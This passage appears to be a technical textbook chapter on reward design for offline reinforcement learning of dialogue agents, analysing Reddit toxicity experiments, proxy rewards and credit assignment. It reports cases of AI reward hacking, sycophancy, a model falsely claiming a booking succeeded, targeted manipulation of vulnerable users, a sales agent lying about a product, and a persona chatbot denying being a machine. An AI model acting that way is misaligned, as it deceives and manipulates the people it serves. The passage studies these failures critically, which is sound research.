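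## Unwanted content in the logs and in the reward

A developer may not want a reply even if it is fluent. The model may copy something unwanted from the logs, such as the sarcasm of a few employees, or the reward may favour the unwanted reply. For example, if the shop rewards its agent for every thank-you message, the agent can earn a high reward by promising everyone a refund, even if the refunds are never paid.

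These causes need different remedies, and a model fine-tuned on the logs without rewards helps to tell them apart. Its faults come from the logs or from its earlier training on other text. If a fault appears or gets worse only when training uses a reward, the reward is the more likely cause.

### Two rewards for the same comments

The Reddit agents that Snell and colleagues trained show both causes. They learned from 4 million comments, with separate agents for two kinds of reward:

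- The **toxicity reward** comes from an automatic filter that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, offered to developers. A comment gets 0 if the filter rates it non-toxic, −5 if moderately toxic and −10 if toxic.
- The **upvote reward** is +10 if readers gave the comment a positive total of votes and 0 if the total was negative. It ignores the size of the total because comments in large forums collect far more votes than comments in small ones.

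The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, on a separate part of the data to predict the popularity of new comments. They trained some agents on the real votes and others on RoBERTa's predictions.

### Toxic comments copied from the logs

The table shows results for the toxicity reward. Entropy again measures how varied the comments are. The right-hand columns come from a second experiment with deliberately unreliable labels.

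| Agent | Average reward | Entropy | Average reward, noisy labels | Entropy, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −3.51 | 138 | −3.48 | 127 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | −0.74 | 81 | −1.61 | 91 |
| ILQL, β = 4 | −0.47 | 151 | −0.53 | 157 |
| ILQL, β = 8 | −0.12 | 79 | −0.23 | 73 |
| ILQL, β = 32 | 0.00 | 2 | 0.00 | 9 |
| Single-step, β = 4 | −0.34 | 111 | −0.41 | 109 |
| Single-step, β = 8 | −0.07 | 38 | −0.13 | 42 |
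| Single-step, β = 32 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

An average score of −3.51 means that the filter flagged between 35% and 70% of the fine-tuned model's comments, depending on how many of those were only moderately toxic. This model was trained without a reward, so it was imitating the comments in its training data. Filtered fine-tuning used only comments that the filter had scored 0, yet the filter still flagged between 7% and 15% of the resulting model's comments.

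ILQL's perfect score comes from β = 32, where its comments had lost almost all their variety. The comparison at β = 8 is fairer, because ILQL's comments were about as varied as those of filtered fine-tuning. ILQL still scored much better, at −0.12 against −0.74. At β = 4 its comments were both less toxic and more varied than those of filtered fine-tuning. With weaker steering, ILQL scored worse than filtered fine-tuning, at −1.16 for β = 2 and −2.15 for β = 1.

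Single-step learning also reached 0.00, and at intermediate settings it lost about as much variety as ILQL for the same gain in reward. The experiment therefore shows a benefit from learning values, but it gives no evidence that repeated backups are necessary. Repeated backups have little opportunity to help in this task because the interaction ends with the agent's comment.

### Why filtering leaves toxic comments in

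Snell and colleagues suggest two reasons. Removing bad examples does not teach a model what to avoid, because the model is never trained on them paired with a low reward. Filtering also treats each label as correct, whereas a value estimate averages over labels that disagree.

Suppose the shop's staff end their messages with either a plain line or a sarcastic one, equally often. Raters always give the plain line 0. Half of them find the sarcastic line harmless and give it 0, and the other half give it −10. A filter that keeps only messages scored 0 removes half of the sarcastic ones. One in three of the remaining messages is sarcastic, so a model trained on them is sarcastic a third of the time, and its average score is −1.67.

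A value network trained on all the messages learns a value of −5 for the sarcastic line and 0 for the plain one. With β = 1, ILQL's rule multiplies the odds against sarcasm by e⁵, or about 148, so the agent is sarcastic less than 1% of the time.

The noisy-label experiment tests this explanation by randomly replacing the −5 reward of each moderately toxic comment with 0 or −10. The expected reward is still −5, so a method that averages rewards has the same target, but half of these comments now pass the filter. The score of filtered fine-tuning fell from −0.74 to −1.61, while that of ILQL at β = 8 fell only from −0.12 to −0.23.

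This is good evidence that averaging matters. It is weaker evidence that a model needs bad examples to learn what to avoid, because filtered fine-tuning and ILQL differ in other ways too. In one example that fits this idea, the filtered model wrote "And they censor your comments on this horrible site", and ILQL's value network gave the token "censor" an advantage of −0.9. At β = 4, that cuts the token's weight to about 3% of what it would otherwise be.

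As with long conversations, the network averages out the noise in the labels only if it generalises across similar comments instead of memorising each label.

Averaging also cannot correct errors that all go in the same direction. If a filter consistently flags a harmless dialect, the value network will learn to avoid it. Real disagreement among readers is harder to handle, because a remark that deeply offends one reader in ten still gets only a mild average penalty. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that offline reinforcement learning would not be ideal where a system must meet fairness constraints.

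### What a perfect score covers

The 41 people who compared the variety of ILQL's comments also judged whether individual comments were toxic. The comments came from 128 samples per agent.

| Agent | Ratings of "toxic" | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ILQL, β = 32 | 0 of 164 | 0% |
| ILQL, β = 4 | 4 of 164 | 2.4% |
| Single-step | 0 of 159 | 0% |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 12 of 158 | 7.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 43 of 159 | 27% |

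People ranked the methods in much the same order as the filter did, so the improvement was not just an artefact of the filter. However, they called 27% of the fine-tuned model's comments toxic, while the filter flagged at least 35%.

The two zeros are limited evidence because ILQL's comments at β = 32 varied so little that the 164 ratings covered very few different texts. The result at β = 4 is a better guide to how an agent that people might want to use would behave.

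An average can also hide rare failures. Even if 1,024 varied test comments, the number used in the automatic evaluation, produced no flags, the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, showed this with a case small enough to calculate exactly. They trained a small language model to complete "This man is a" with at most two tokens, then added up the probability of every completion that contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. Several training methods produced almost identical average rewards but very different probabilities of a bad completion.

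Zhao and colleagues trained their model online, and standard methods stalled because training could directly penalise a bad completion only after the model had written it. Corrections therefore became rarer as bad completions did. The team solved this by training a second model to search for likely but badly rewarded completions, which about doubled the computation per training step.

In offline training, toxic comments in the logs remain in the dataset, so the value network trains on them in every pass, however polite the agent's replies have become. This helps the agent avoid only the kinds of bad text that the logs contain.

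A filter's score also covers only what the filter can detect. For example, a shop's reply "Your refund will arrive tomorrow" contains nothing toxic, but if the shop doesn't intend to pay, it is worse than most rude replies.

### When the reward ignores toxicity

The agents trained on upvotes averaged −5.00 on the toxicity reward, whether they learned from real or predicted votes, which is worse than the fine-tuned model's −3.51. Given the margin of error, this difference seems to support a narrower conclusion than that training for popularity made the agents more toxic.

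The margin was 0.00. It would have been about 0.16 if half the comments had scored −10 and the other half 0, so the filter must have given practically every comment the same −5. These agents also had an entropy between about 0.2 and 0.8 nats, which is equivalent to choosing from only one or two comments. The score may therefore reflect only how the filter scored a couple of stock phrases, and the filter was stricter than the human raters.

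Comments did not need to be toxic to score well on predicted upvotes either. The agent trained to avoid toxic comments scored 9.07 out of 10, although it had never trained on votes, while the fine-tuned model scored 4.87. The upvote reward did not measure toxicity. An agent trained on such a reward can settle on any phrase that scores well, including one the developer would have ruled out.

The upvote scores are also hard to interpret. The agents trained on predicted votes scored a perfect 10, but the model that graded them had also supplied their reward. Snell and colleagues found that people could not reliably judge whether a comment would be popular, so there was no independent check on the scores.

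Votes are a *proxy*, a measurable substitute for what the developer wants. An agent that raises the proxy without achieving the real aim is *reward hacking*. Even an unbiased proxy becomes less reliable when an agent optimises it, because choosing the highest scores favours upward errors, just as it does with Q-values. Suppose a reply's score is its quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. A reply that scores 4 points above average is then expected to be only 2 points better than average.

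### Adding rewards or setting a limit

A developer who cares about both popularity and toxicity could add the rewards together:

r = u + λt

Here u is the upvote reward, t is the toxicity reward and λ is the weight on toxicity. Suppose a cruel joke has an expected upvote reward of 10 and a toxicity reward of −10. With λ = 0.5, its total is 5, so the agent prefers a kind reply with an upvote reward of 6 and no toxicity. But if the best harmless reply to another post has an upvote reward of only 4, the agent prefers the joke. With a weighted sum, the agent still chooses a toxic reply when the harmless alternatives have low enough upvote rewards.

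A constraint sets a limit instead. The agent maximises the average of u, subject to

P(t < 0) ≤ δ

where δ might be one flagged comment in a thousand. Training can then raise λ for as long as the agent exceeds the limit, so the developer doesn't have to guess the right price. A stricter version blocks every flagged draft before anyone sees it.

Toxicity suits this approach because a developer can check it without users. The agent writes replies to logged posts, and the filter scores them. The same method cannot limit how many customers complain, because logs don't contain customers' reactions to new replies. A limit that relies on a filter also covers only what the filter detects, so an agent rewarded for popularity can still make harmful remarks that the filter misses.

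### Models trained on users' approval

Companies have since trained much larger models on their users' reactions. The examples below all use online training, so they are evidence about the rewards rather than about ILQL.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million logged examples to predict which replies from Meta's chatbot would get a heart emoji from users. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model using that prediction as a reward, along with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, varied the weight on hearts, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

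| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

Users often leave a heart as a conversation ends, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Goodbyes were a sign that a conversation had gone well, but training rewarded them as if they were the cause, so the model learned to end conversations. With the highest weight, it kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

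Some evidence supported using hearts as a proxy. People who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot, and across ten earlier versions, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the real rate. But none of those versions had been trained directly on hearts, so the correlation could not show what would happen when one was.

The helpfulness reward did not prevent the problem, perhaps because each reward had its own set of prompts. A needless goodbye in response to a prompt from the hearts set would not have directly lowered the helpfulness reward. Han and colleagues suggest, but did not test, rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, which would be a constraint of the kind described above.

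A method that optimizes reward over whole conversations might avoid this trick, since ending early loses any hearts that later replies would have earned. This would not help if most people leave only one heart, at the end.

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

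The approval data also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but their approval was a poor check on a model that had been trained on approval. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

Training with simulated users has produced more deliberate deception. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model over several rounds, collecting new conversations and ratings from simulated users each time. In one task, the model tries to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tend to rate the model badly when it admits the error. The model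 learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

In another task, simulated users asked for support with problems such as drug use. Even when only 2% of them rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving the rest sensible advice. The change would barely affect an average over all users. Standard tests for toxicity and flattery also often failed to detect it. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data helped in some cases, but in others it led to subtler manipulation.

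Other language models played the users here, and the researchers wrote some of the scenarios so that harmful advice would be rewarded. The results therefore show that such behaviour can emerge, but not how common it would be with real customers.

An agent trained offline can learn a deception from the logs, even though it cannot invent one, try it on customers and learn that it works. If one employee in a hundred promised refunds that never came, and customers rated the chat before finding out, those promises would have high rewards. Plain fine-tuning would reproduce them about 1% of the time. A value-based method could make them far more common, because it is designed to find rare choices that lead to high rewards.

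### Caution does not correct a bad reward

ILQL's conservatism term targets tokens missing from the logs, but a flawed reward produces wrong values for behaviour that the logs do contain. Farewells attracted more hearts in Meta's data, so even an accurate estimate of future hearts could favour them. Staying close to the logged behaviour limits how far the agent moves towards the wrong aim, but it doesn't correct the reward.

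*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper, claims that stricter offline training increases reward hacking when the model later trains online. Its offline stage used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which is not a value-based method. DPO trains a model on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. In DPO, a higher β keeps the model closer to its starting point, which is the opposite of what a higher β does in ILQL.

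The researchers trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at three values of β, then trained each version online on school mathematics problems. The reward was the average score from three learned reward models, a proxy for correct answers, which the researchers measured but did not reward. To measure the damage, they divided the proxy reward and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracted the scaled accuracy from the scaled reward, and summed the difference wherever it was positive. The total was 31.1 at the lowest β, 43.0 at the middle one and 145.8 at the highest.

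That is weak support for a general rule. Three results in random order would be in increasing order one time in six, so the ordering cannot justify the paper's claim of statistical significance at the 5% level. The online stage also penalised departures from the starting model, and the penalty formula included β, so the three runs differed in their online training as well as their offline training.

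The damage measure also has a problem. For most of the training the gap was negative, meaning that accuracy was ahead of the proxy, and in the run with the lowest β it reached about −3 million. A starting accuracy of zero could explain this figure, because the formula adds about 0.0000001 to the starting value to avoid dividing by zero, which would turn a later accuracy of 36% into roughly 3 million. The damage measure ignores negative gaps, so the lowest β may have looked safest partly because of this scaling.

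The proposed mechanism is also poorly supported. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high β makes the model's replies less varied, leaving it fewer ways to improve without exploiting the reward models. But the three versions had almost the same entropy before online training, between 0.81 and 0.82, and the proof in the appendix shows entropy rising with β, which contradicts the argument. The three reward models did disagree more about replies from the high-β versions, with an average spread of 2.09 at the highest β and 1.80 at the lowest. That could make the reward models easier to exploit, but it is only a correlation across three runs.

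## Where the reward for a logged conversation comes from

Most conversation logs don't include rewards, so a developer has to decide how to score each conversation or reply. Different scoring choices can train an agent to behave in opposite ways, even with the same logs.

In the refund conversation, suppose the customer has just given her order number and the logs contain three replies:

- **Reply A:** "I have issued your refund."
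- **Reply B:** "Oh no, how did it break? Was the box damaged, or did the kettle leak when you used it?"
- **Reply C:** "I am so sorry about your kettle. I will make sure you get your money back today."

After A, the customer confirms that the matter is settled. After B, she demands a manager and then gets her refund. After C, she thanks the agent and leaves, but nobody issues the refund, and a week later she posts a complaint.

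The outcome reward in the table uses the shop's usual scale and is set after the complaint comes in. The rule gives 1 point for a question mark and 0.5 for a reply of at least fifteen words. The judge is a language model that reads the chat up to the reply and rates the reply's warmth and helpfulness out of 10. The judge's scores in the table are invented but plausible.

| Reply | Outcome | Rule | Judge |
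|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| B | −1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1 | 1.5 | 5 |
| C | −2 | 0.5 | 9 |

An agent trained on outcomes would learn to send A, one trained on the rule would send B, and one trained on the judge's scores would send C. The outcome reward also depends on when the shop records it. If the shop had scored the conversation as soon as the chat closed, C would have earned +1, the same as A.

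### Four sources of reward

| Source | Calculation | Timing | What it misses | How an agent could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcome | A number from a business record, such as a sale price | At the end or later | How the agent achieved the outcome | False promises that close the deal |
| Rule | A score based on strings, counts or completed steps | After any reply, or at the end | Meaning | Padding and needless questions |
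| Classifier or learned reward model | A prediction of how people would label the text | After any reply, or at the end | Anything the labels left out | Phrases that the model overrates |
| Language-model judge | A score based on written instructions | After any reply, or at the end | Facts outside the transcript | Confident claims that the transcript can't disprove |

A recorded outcome is the hardest of these to fake, but it can still reward dishonesty. In a sample conversation from Verma and colleagues, their bargaining agent CHAI is selling an iPhone listed at $135. It tells the buyer that the phone comes with a charger, and that it bought the phone new from an Apple store and used it for only a month, none of which is in the advertisement. CHAI then agrees to sell for $100, which earns a reward of about 7.4, the same as an honest sale at that price would earn.

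Rules can reward progress as well as the final result. *Multi-Agent Task-Oriented Dialog Policy Learning with Role-Aware Reward Decomposition* (2020) trains a simulated user and a system together, so its method is online. The simulated user is penalized for an empty turn, or for asking for information before it has stated all its requirements. Both agents receive a small penalty every turn, a reward for completing part of the task, and another for completing all of it. These rules require a structured record of what the user wants, which ordinary chat logs lack, whereas rules that match strings, like the yes/no penalties in the picture game, require only the text.

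A classifier trained on human labels can score text that nobody has labelled, as the toxicity filter did for Reddit comments. It may be accurate on logged replies that resemble its training data but less accurate on new replies that an agent writes.

Language-model judges can follow instructions that would be hard to write as rules. *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* uses one to train agents offline for counselling and charity appeals. Good conversations are rare in such logs, so a language model reads each finished conversation and suggests better replies, and another model writes how the conversation might have continued. These invented conversations have no recorded outcome, so the judge scores each one as a whole. Its instructions describe the task and include several logged conversations with their real rewards, which help keep its scores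 on the same scale.

Even when the judge scores a simulated conversation correctly, the reward can be unreliable, because the conversation may include a donation that no real person would have made. The researchers found that many off-the-shelf language models simulated people who were too agreeable, so they fine-tuned their model on the logs. They also trained a second version on the quarter of conversations with the lowest rewards, to simulate people who are harder to persuade.

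Reducing a judgement to one number also discards information. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, point out that a correct but wordy answer and a concise one full of typos might both score 0.8. They train a model offline on replies paired with written criticism instead of scores, then ask it for a reply that would earn praise. A second stage continues the training online. Their method learns from feedback on single replies, whereas ILQL needs numbers it can add up over a conversation.

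### Rewarding consistency

The methods described so far keep text coherent mainly by holding the agent close to a language model. A developer can also reward coherence directly, but training then needs some incoherent replies as examples. Logs of human conversations contain few of these, so nearly every reply would get the same score and the model would have little to learn from.

Shea and Yu (2023), in *Building Persona Consistent Dialogue Agents with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, based their rewards on existing human labels. They used PersonaChat, a set of 10,907 conversations in which crowdworkers played characters described in a few sentences. A second dataset pairs sentences from PersonaChat, with human labels for whether they agree, contradict each other or are unrelated. Shea and Yu added one sentence of a pair to a speaker's description and used the other as that speaker's next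 reply. A reply that agreed with the description got +1, and one that contradicted it got −1. After leaving out unrelated replies, they had about 42,000 examples.

In one example, the description gives London as the speaker's birthplace, and a reply about growing up in a very small town gets a reward of −1. A person wrote that reply, so it is fluent even though it contradicts the description. The model can therefore learn to avoid contradictions without training on broken text.

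Shea and Yu trained the 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta, entirely offline. They used a policy gradient, which changes the model's probabilities directly instead of learning a Q-function. Each example contributes an update of

w × r × ∇ log π(a|s)

Here r is the reward of +1 or −1, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction that makes the reply more likely. The weight w is meant to correct for the fact that the new model did not write the logged replies. Shea and Yu compared two approximations:

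- **GOLD**, which Snell and colleagues also tested, sets w to the new model's own probability for the reply.
- **VaRMI**, their own method, sets w to 1 for good replies and to the model's probability for contradictory ones.

VaRMI therefore amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on good replies, plus a penalty that is largest for the contradictions the model is most likely to write.

Each model first ranked 31 possible replies in each of 542 stored dialogues. Then 90 people, 30 per model, chatted with the models for at least seven turns and rated quality and consistency out of 5.

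| Model | Dialogues in which a contradictory reply ranked first | Quality | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | 30.6% | 3.20 | 3.67 |
| With GOLD | 19.9% | 2.77 | 4.30 |
| With VaRMI | 20.3% | 3.33 | 3.97 |

GOLD made the chatbot more consistent but less pleasant to talk to. Several users complained that it ignored what they had said and talked about its character instead. The reward probably encouraged this, because stating a fact from the description earned +1 and the training data had no sensible replies about anything else. VaRMI used the same reward and drew fewer such complaints, so the weighting mattered too.

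The evidence that VaRMI improved quality is weak. The gain of 0.13 points was statistically significant only after adjusting for how strict each rater was, and each person rated just one model, so the adjustment was based on little information.

Shea and Yu also acknowledge a more serious flaw. The reward encourages the chatbot to deny being a machine when a user asks, because an honest answer will almost certainly contradict its character.

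### Rewarding emotional engagement

Cho, Takahashi and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Action Exploration for Dialogue Generation*, tried to reward replies that show interest in the other person. They used DailyDialog, a dataset of about 13,000 everyday conversations in which people had labelled the emotion and purpose of each utterance. The reward for each reply adds four scores:

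| Aim | Score |
|---|---|
| Avoid dull replies | A penalty of up to 1 for resembling phrases such as "I don't know" |
| Show surprise | Up to 1, from the dataset's emotion label |
| Write longer replies | −0.2 below 5 tokens, 0 for 5–9, 0.2 for 10–14, and 0.5 for 15 or more |
| Ask questions | Up to 1, from the dataset's label for purpose |

A fifteen-token question that expresses surprise can receive a reward of 2.5, before any penalty for dullness, even if the user has just mentioned a death in the family.

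The *dual-granularity* method trains two Q-functions offline using the SARSA backup. One estimates the value of each of 19 topics, and the other the value of a complete reply. A language model is asked to write five replies on the highest-valued topic, the second Q-function selects one, and the agent learns to imitate that reply. This searches for good replies more efficiently, although the language model kept to the requested topic only 28–36% of the time.

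The agents learned the rewarded behaviors. With GODEL, one of the four language models tested, average reply length rose from 9.5 to 15.3 tokens, the share of replies with a question rose from 32% to 56%, and the share with a word such as "Wow" or "Really?" rose from 6% to 23%. These figures don't measure whether people liked the replies.

Ten people chatted with every agent and rated it from 0 to 2. For GODEL, the average empathy score rose from 0.8 to 1.7 and the quality score from 1.5 to 1.7. But under the scoring guide for empathy, an agent got 0 if its replies were mostly short and 1 if some of them asked a question or conveyed emotion, so the human ratings partly measured the same features as the reward. With two of the other language models, a simpler method without the topic search got higher quality ratings.

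### Dividing one score among many turns

A customer's rating after a half-hour conversation does not identify which replies she liked. Working this out is called *credit assignment*. Value-based training does it by carrying the final reward back through the conversation. A developer can also divide the score in advance, so that each turn has its own reward. Usually the parts must add up to the whole:

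R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Here R is the score for the conversation and T is the number of turns. Many ways of dividing the score among the turns satisfy this equation. A score of 9 for three turns could become 3, 3 and 3, or 0, 0 and 9. Comparing many conversations helps to choose among the possible divisions, because some kinds of reply may appear more often in the successful conversations.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, derived a reward for each turn from a single rating of the whole conversation. They used 1,656 recorded video calls that averaged 31 minutes. After each call, participants rated how positive or negative they had felt. The researchers trained a reward model to score each turn, minimising the squared difference between this rating and the sum of the scores. In a second version, they also trained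 it to predict the listener's facial expression, scored 1 if positive and 0 otherwise.

They then used each reward model to train Llama 2 online. Crowdworkers judged the trained models' replies, and the table shows how often each model met a criterion.

| Model | Positive | Would talk to it again | Sensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 without this training | 26.7% | 28.0% | 80.3% |
| Divided score only | 16.3% | 11.3% | 69.0% |
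| Facial expression only | 25.3% | 26.0% | 90.0% |
| Both | 44.3% | 41.7% | 80.7% |

Training on the divided score alone made the model worse. The reward model gave nearly the same score to every turn, so it provided little guidance about what to say. Facial expressions supplied some of the missing information about individual replies. The results are promising, but each training method was run only once.

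*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) replaces the least-squares division with a language model. The model takes the whole transcript and the final score, and divides the score among one speaker's utterances. In a second version, the transcript also includes descriptions of the listener's voice, gaze and expression. A smaller model learns to predict each utterance's share from text alone and supplies the reward for online training.

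In one call, a speaker asks whether the other person has finished college. The version without the listener's reactions scored this friendly-looking question as neutral or slightly positive, while the version with them scored it as clearly negative, perhaps because the listener looked uncomfortable. Across the dataset, the text-only rewards were no higher for replies that drew a positive expression than for other replies. This is a serious limitation for offline dialogue training because most chat logs contain no faces or voices.

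Both versions improved on plain Llama 2 in human ratings of the video-call data, but neither was clearly better than Lee and colleagues' earlier method. On a set of emotional-support conversations, the version with listener reactions raised the share of raters who would talk to the model again from 17% to 40%, but the share of replies judged sensible fell from 92% to 77%. Small edits to the instructions could also change the divided scores considerably.

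### Sotopia-RL

Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, drop the requirement that the parts add up. They train agents in Sotopia, a set of role-played situations such as negotiations, in which each character has a private goal. The language model GPT-4o scores how well a character achieved its goal. It then reads the whole conversation and gives each utterance a weight between 0 and 1 for its contribution. The reward for an utterance is

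rₜ = G × Aₜ

where G is the score for the conversation and Aₜ is the weight.

Yu and colleagues compared this with three other ways of dividing the score. The middle column shows what each might give the shop's greeting, its request for the order number and its refund message if the conversation scored 9. The right-hand column shows the trained agents' average goal score out of 10 on Sotopia's hardest situations.

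| Division | Example rewards | Goal score |
|---|---|---|
| Full score for every utterance | 9, 9, 9 | 5.61 |
| Full score for one chosen utterance | 0, 0, 9 | 6.64 |
| Shares that add up to the score | 0.9, 2.7, 5.4 | 6.74 |
| Independent weights | 1.8, 6.3, 9 | 7.21 |

An agent trained only to imitate GPT-4o's conversations scored 6.76, and only the independent weights improved on that. Giving every utterance the full score did much worse, probably because it rewards a bad reply whenever the rest of the conversation goes well.

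The final version also rewards building a relationship and seeking knowledge. It rescales each dimension's score to between 0 and 1 and averages them with the goal reward. This raised the goal score to 7.81. Rewarding only relationship building gave a goal score of 7.24, slightly higher than rewarding only the goal. Replies that build rapport evidently help in these situations.

The rescaling subtracts the lowest reward and divides by the range. If the lowest and highest rewards come from the same conversation, G cancels out, and a good reply in a failed conversation gets the same reward as one in a successful conversation. If they come from the whole dataset, G still affects the reward. It is unclear from the published formula which version the researchers used.

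The trained agent's goal score was much higher when GPT-4o could read the whole conversation before scoring each utterance (7.81) than when it couldn't see what came next (6.69). This is encouraging for offline training because logs already contain the rest of each conversation.

People rated the agent with three dimensions only 0.09 higher than the goal-only agent (5.89 against 5.80), while GPT-4o rated it 0.60 higher (7.81 against 7.21). Yu and colleagues argue that their agents did not exploit the judge, since the improvement held across five evaluator models and five conversation partners. But language models may share preferences that people don't, so this doesn't rule out exploitation.

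These independent weights could also cause a problem in ILQL, which adds up rewards over the conversation, whereas Yu and colleagues trained their agent to maximise the reward for one utterance at a time. In the shop example, the three rewards add up to 17.1 before discounting, although the conversation scored only 9. Two extra pleasantries with weights of 0.2 each would add another 3.6, so an agent trained on these rewards could learn to prolong the conversation. Shares that add up to the score would not create this incentive.

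### Faults that stay hidden until deployment

The studies in this section trained their agents in different ways:

| Work | Reward | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Verma and colleagues | Sale price | Offline |
| *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* | Outcome or judge's score for the conversation | Offline |
| Shea and Yu | Human label for each reply | Offline |
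| Cho and colleagues | Sum of four scores for each reply | Offline |
| Luo and colleagues | Written feedback on single replies | Offline, then online |
| *Multi-Agent Task-Oriented Dialog Policy Learning with Role-Aware Reward Decomposition* | Rules for turns and completed tasks | Online |
| Lee and colleagues | Divided score plus facial expression | Online |
| *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* | Score divided by a language model | Online |
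| Yu and colleagues | Weighted scores for each utterance | Online, using labels made after earlier conversations |

During online training, a developer can read the agent's new replies and notice, say, that every one ends with a question. ILQL trains on replies that people wrote, so this behaviour appears only when the agent starts writing its own. But a fault can still go unnoticed in online training. Lee and colleagues' agent, for example, learned from a fixed reward model, with no live listener to react to its replies.

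Testing the reward on more logs may not reveal the fault either. Questions, like the goodbyes in Meta's data, may indicate that a conversation is going well, so a reward for them could look accurate until an agent started asking questions to earn it.

An offline test can miss differences in quality that people notice in conversation. Shea and Yu's ranking test on stored dialogues found no significant difference between GOLD and VaRMI, but people who chatted with the two models rated GOLD's quality 0.56 points lower than VaRMI's.

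Before launch, a developer can have the agent reply to logged messages and ask people to read the replies. Readers would probably notice the needless questions in reply B. The problem with reply C would be harder to notice, because its promise of a refund looks kind and helpful until the money fails to arrive. To find it, the shop would need to run a limited trial with real customers and record what happened after each chat ended.

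## What reward shaping does for convergence

Even after the shop has chosen a reward, the agent may learn slowly because most of the reward arrives at the end of the conversation. *Reward shaping* adds intermediate rewards to make learning easier. Developers usually hope this will help training converge, but convergence can mean three different things.

| What converges | How to check it | Why it may not be enough |
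|---|---|---|
| The loss | It stops falling | The average loss can be tiny while most values are wrong |
| The values | Every Q-value equals its reward plus the discounted value of what follows | The values may be exact for a badly chosen reward |
| The agent's performance | New conversations go as well as the developer hoped | Logs alone can't show this |

When the only reward comes at the end of a conversation, the loss can be low even though the values are wrong. Suppose a conversation has 300 agent tokens and a single reward of +1 on the last one. If every value starts at zero, the prediction and its target are both zero at the first 299 tokens. Only the last token has an error, so the average squared error is 1/300, or about 0.003, before any training. With no discounting, however, all 300 values should be 1. A flat loss curve may just mean that the reward has not yet propagated back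 to the first tokens.

### A table of values converges without shaping

The mathematics is simplest for a program that stores a separate value for every history instead of using a network. One sweep applies the Q and V backups to the whole table. Take two copies of the table with different starting values, and let D be the largest difference between their V-values. Both copies use the same rewards, so after one sweep their Q-values differ by at most γD. An expectile can't move further than the numbers it averages, so the new V-values also differ by at most γD. After n sweeps the difference is at most

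γⁿ D

With γ = 0.99, 459 sweeps shrink any difference between the two copies to less than 1% of its original size, so both approach the same values wherever they started. Leaving aside ILQL's conservatism term, this holds for any bounded reward, even one that is late, rare or badly chosen.

Convergence is even easier for logged conversations. A conversation can't return to an earlier history because its history only grows, and every conversation ends. The table is therefore exact after as many sweeps as the longest conversation has tokens, even with γ = 1.

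So in principle, the values converge without shaping. The proof does not cover the third kind of convergence, because the values converge just as reliably for a reward that encourages false promises.

### A reward that is 300 tokens away

A network trained on limited data has problems that the table does not. First, discounting shrinks distant rewards. At γ = 0.99, a reward 300 tokens away keeps about 5% of its size (0.99³⁰⁰) if each step is a token. If each step is a whole turn, a reward 20 turns away keeps 82%.

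In the shop, a settled refund and a complaint differ by 3 points. Discounted over 300 tokens, that difference shrinks to 0.15, which an ordinary error in the network's estimates can hide. Discounted over twenty turn-level steps, it is still 2.45. Discounting over tokens also makes advantages smaller near the start of a conversation, so the same β steers the opening replies less than the final ones.

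One-step backups are also slow, because each moves the reward back by only one token. In ILQL, each step also depends on a target network that moves 0.5% of the way toward the current network per update, so it lags about 200 updates behind. If every token had a separate value, the reward would need roughly 300 × 200 = 60,000 updates to travel back 300 tokens to the opening, even if each update covered every conversation. With twenty turn-level steps, it would need 4,000. A real network is probably much faster because it uses the same weights for every token, so a change at one position also changes the values of similar histories, though this can spread errors too.

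Developers can also handle distant rewards without shaping. Raising the discount factor γ to 0.999 preserves 74% of a reward 300 tokens away, but it also changes how much the agent values later outcomes. Developers can instead treat each turn as a step, or use a backup that covers several logged steps at once, as Kim and Oh do.

### Intermediate rewards that leave the goal alone

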